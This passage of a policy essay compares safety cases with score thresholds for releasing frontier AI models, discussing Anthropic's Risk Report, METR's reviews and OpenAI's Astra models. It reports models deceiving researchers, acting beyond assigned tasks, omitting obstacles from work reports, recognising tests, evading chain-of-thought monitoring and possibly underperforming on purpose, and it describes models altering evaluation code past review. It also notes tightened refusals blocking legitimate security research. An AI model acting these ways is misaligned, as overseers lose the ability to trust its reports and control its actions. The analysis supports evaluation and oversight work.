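A company can avoid some of this vagueness by writing a safety case, as DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that these structured arguments come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

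A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Suppose a company wants to show that its agent won't destroy a customer's records. It could argue that the agent isn't capable of it, that its account has no permission to delete anything, or that the agent is very unlikely to try. Stelling and colleagues call these inability, control and alignment arguments. Test scores can support any of them, but the company has to say which claim each score supports.

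A release can therefore be rejected even when every score is good. For example, the control argument fails if the company tested only the agent's own account but the agent can also use an administrator's account. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case made this kind of objection when they described routes to harm that the case had left out.

The company still decides how to divide up the argument and how much evidence is enough, and it has a financial interest in the conclusion. The quality of a safety case depends on the people who try to find mistakes in it, and they need access to the evidence.

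### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. The section also assesses specific pathways to harm and lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

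The headings of these claims use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, so two readers could agree with the whole argument and still disagree about whether to release the model. In Claim 3, Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. In Claim 6, it says that people or safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the model does have it. One reader might take these phrases to mean 2% and 60%, which leaves a 0.8% chance of undetected misalignment that nothing would stop. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, almost three times as much.

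*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The gap was in a safeguard, so a test of the model's knowledge of chemistry wouldn't have revealed it.

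Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests and it had to rely more on judgement.

METR has reviewed both parts of the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in October and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had Anthropic's internal version of the report but no other evidence, so they could check its reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in a heading that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

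METR had much more access for the section on automated research. It agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In this case, the threshold and the overall argument support different conclusions. A strict if-then rule would require the next set of precautions for a model that might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's approach allows the company to accept that possibility and still conclude from the rest of the evidence that the risk is low. METR's agreement makes that conclusion more credible. However, Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report, and a threshold gives outsiders less protection if the company can change it.

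Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but, according to ETV Bharat, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

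His second reason is serious, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk it describes. But Anthropic could still show the evidence confidentially to a second group of reviewers. This would be worth doing because METR itself says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Companies sometimes stop a release because of test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI stopped the release of a model planned for October 2026. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and attempted actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company gave up a valuable product, at least for a while.

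The tests may not have been the only reason OpenAI scrapped the release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported security incidents and briefly paused training of its most capable systems. OpenAI told reporters that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at communicating what work it had done. That is a judgement about quality, and a different management team could have released the model on the same results.

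OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 along with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that in early tests they were worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions.

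Those omissions are awkward for OpenAI, because poor communication about completed work was one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much more honest than the cancelled model, but comparing it with GPT-6 Astra can't show that. Similar scores on the other alignment tests don't necessarily mean similar behaviour in use either, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

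Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own tests found little progress in the model's biological capabilities since GPT-6 Astra. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. He suspects that the model underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. The testers may also have measured different skills. If release had depended on a strict limit on a biology score, OpenAI's choice of tester could have decided whether the model was released.

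### Releasing a model above the threshold

The cyber results were less ambiguous. Infobae describes an internal test based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI places both new models at "Critical", the higher of its two cyber thresholds. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human involvement, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

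OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but it has to put safeguards in place during development, and stop developing the model further until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In October 2026 it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model at the same level, to all its Plus and Pro subscribers. In practice, OpenAI uses the capability score to determine which safeguards a model needs, then decides whether to release it based on evidence about those safeguards.

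For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on risky cyber requests. The company acknowledges that this blocks some legitimate security research, and it plans to reduce refusals only for a small, separately approved group. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. These tests are useful evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a repeat of that attack, but weaker evidence about the next one, which may take a route nobody has thought to test.

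None of this shows how much of the expected damage the safeguards prevent. SaferAI made the same objection to capability thresholds. A company that waits until a model crosses the threshold then has to work out quickly how much its safeguards help.

### Thresholds and discretion

Supporters of score thresholds worry most about companies' discretion over releases. A company that has spent billions on a model can nearly always find an argument for releasing it, but it has less room to argue if outsiders can enforce a limit.

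Supporters of pathway arguments reply that limiting a benchmark score doesn't protect anyone if the score doesn't measure the risk. In the Chrome test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53.5% and Sol 50.5%. A limit of 52% would block Astra and allow Sol, although the two are almost equally good at the task. Sol could well do more damage, because it costs a quarter as much to use, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts. A limit of 50% would block both models, even if OpenAI offered them only to security teams that repair browsers.

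A regulator could address both sides' concerns by setting limits on individual steps in a pathway. In its self-improvement assessment, OpenAI describes a pathway in which a model alters evaluation results or research code, and the changes get past automated checks and human review. Nobody has good data on how often a model would try this, but a company can measure how well its checks work by planting 50 harmless alterations in its own research and counting how many the reviewers find. The company could promise not to release a model or give it more internal work unless the reviewers find at least 45. This limit is as easy to enforce as one on a benchmark score, and it applies to a step that the harm requires.

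A test with only 50 alterations gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers found 45, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. A model might also hide its alterations better than the staff hid theirs. Even so, if reviewers failed the test, that would be a clear reason to delay release.

Other parts of a risk assessment could vary in form with the evidence available. For common cyberattacks, companies can estimate damage in dollars and compare the estimates with later losses. For biological weapons and loss of control, where there is too little data for such estimates, they can write detailed scenarios and test the barriers in each one. OpenAI says it is developing four such scenarios as it prepares for models that might reach its Critical threshold in biology.

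Evaluation also has to continue after release, because attackers learn and users find new uses for a model. The EU Code requires monitoring of released models, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict one. A regulator with this power can tolerate more uncertainty at the start, especially if the company begins with a small group of users. It can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so an open-weight release needs stronger evidence beforehand. Some harms come from internal use, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, so a review that begins shortly before public release is too late for them.

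### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Regulators could test which kind of evidence better predicts serious incidents by having two independent panels assess every major model before release. One panel would see only the test scores and the limits set in advance. The other would see the company's safety case, its risk estimates and the unredacted evidence behind them. Each panel would name the models it considered most dangerous and seal its answer. After a year, a third group would record which models had been involved in serious incidents.

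Suppose there were 40 models, each panel named 10, and 4 models later caused serious incidents. A panel that chose at random would name one of the four on average, and at least three only about 4% of the time. A panel that named at least three would probably have found something useful in its evidence. If both panels did equally well, regulators could rely on the scores, which are cheaper and easier to enforce.

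The panels would need a way to count models that companies never release. An unreleased model such as GPT-6.1 Astra can't cause a public incident, so a panel that correctly called it dangerous would seem to have raised a false alarm. Companies could let outside researchers study such models in secure test environments and report how often the models exceed their permissions. Safeguards create a similar problem, because a panel's warning may lead a company to prevent the predicted incident. The third group should therefore also count attempts that a safeguard stopped, and companies would have to agree to report them.
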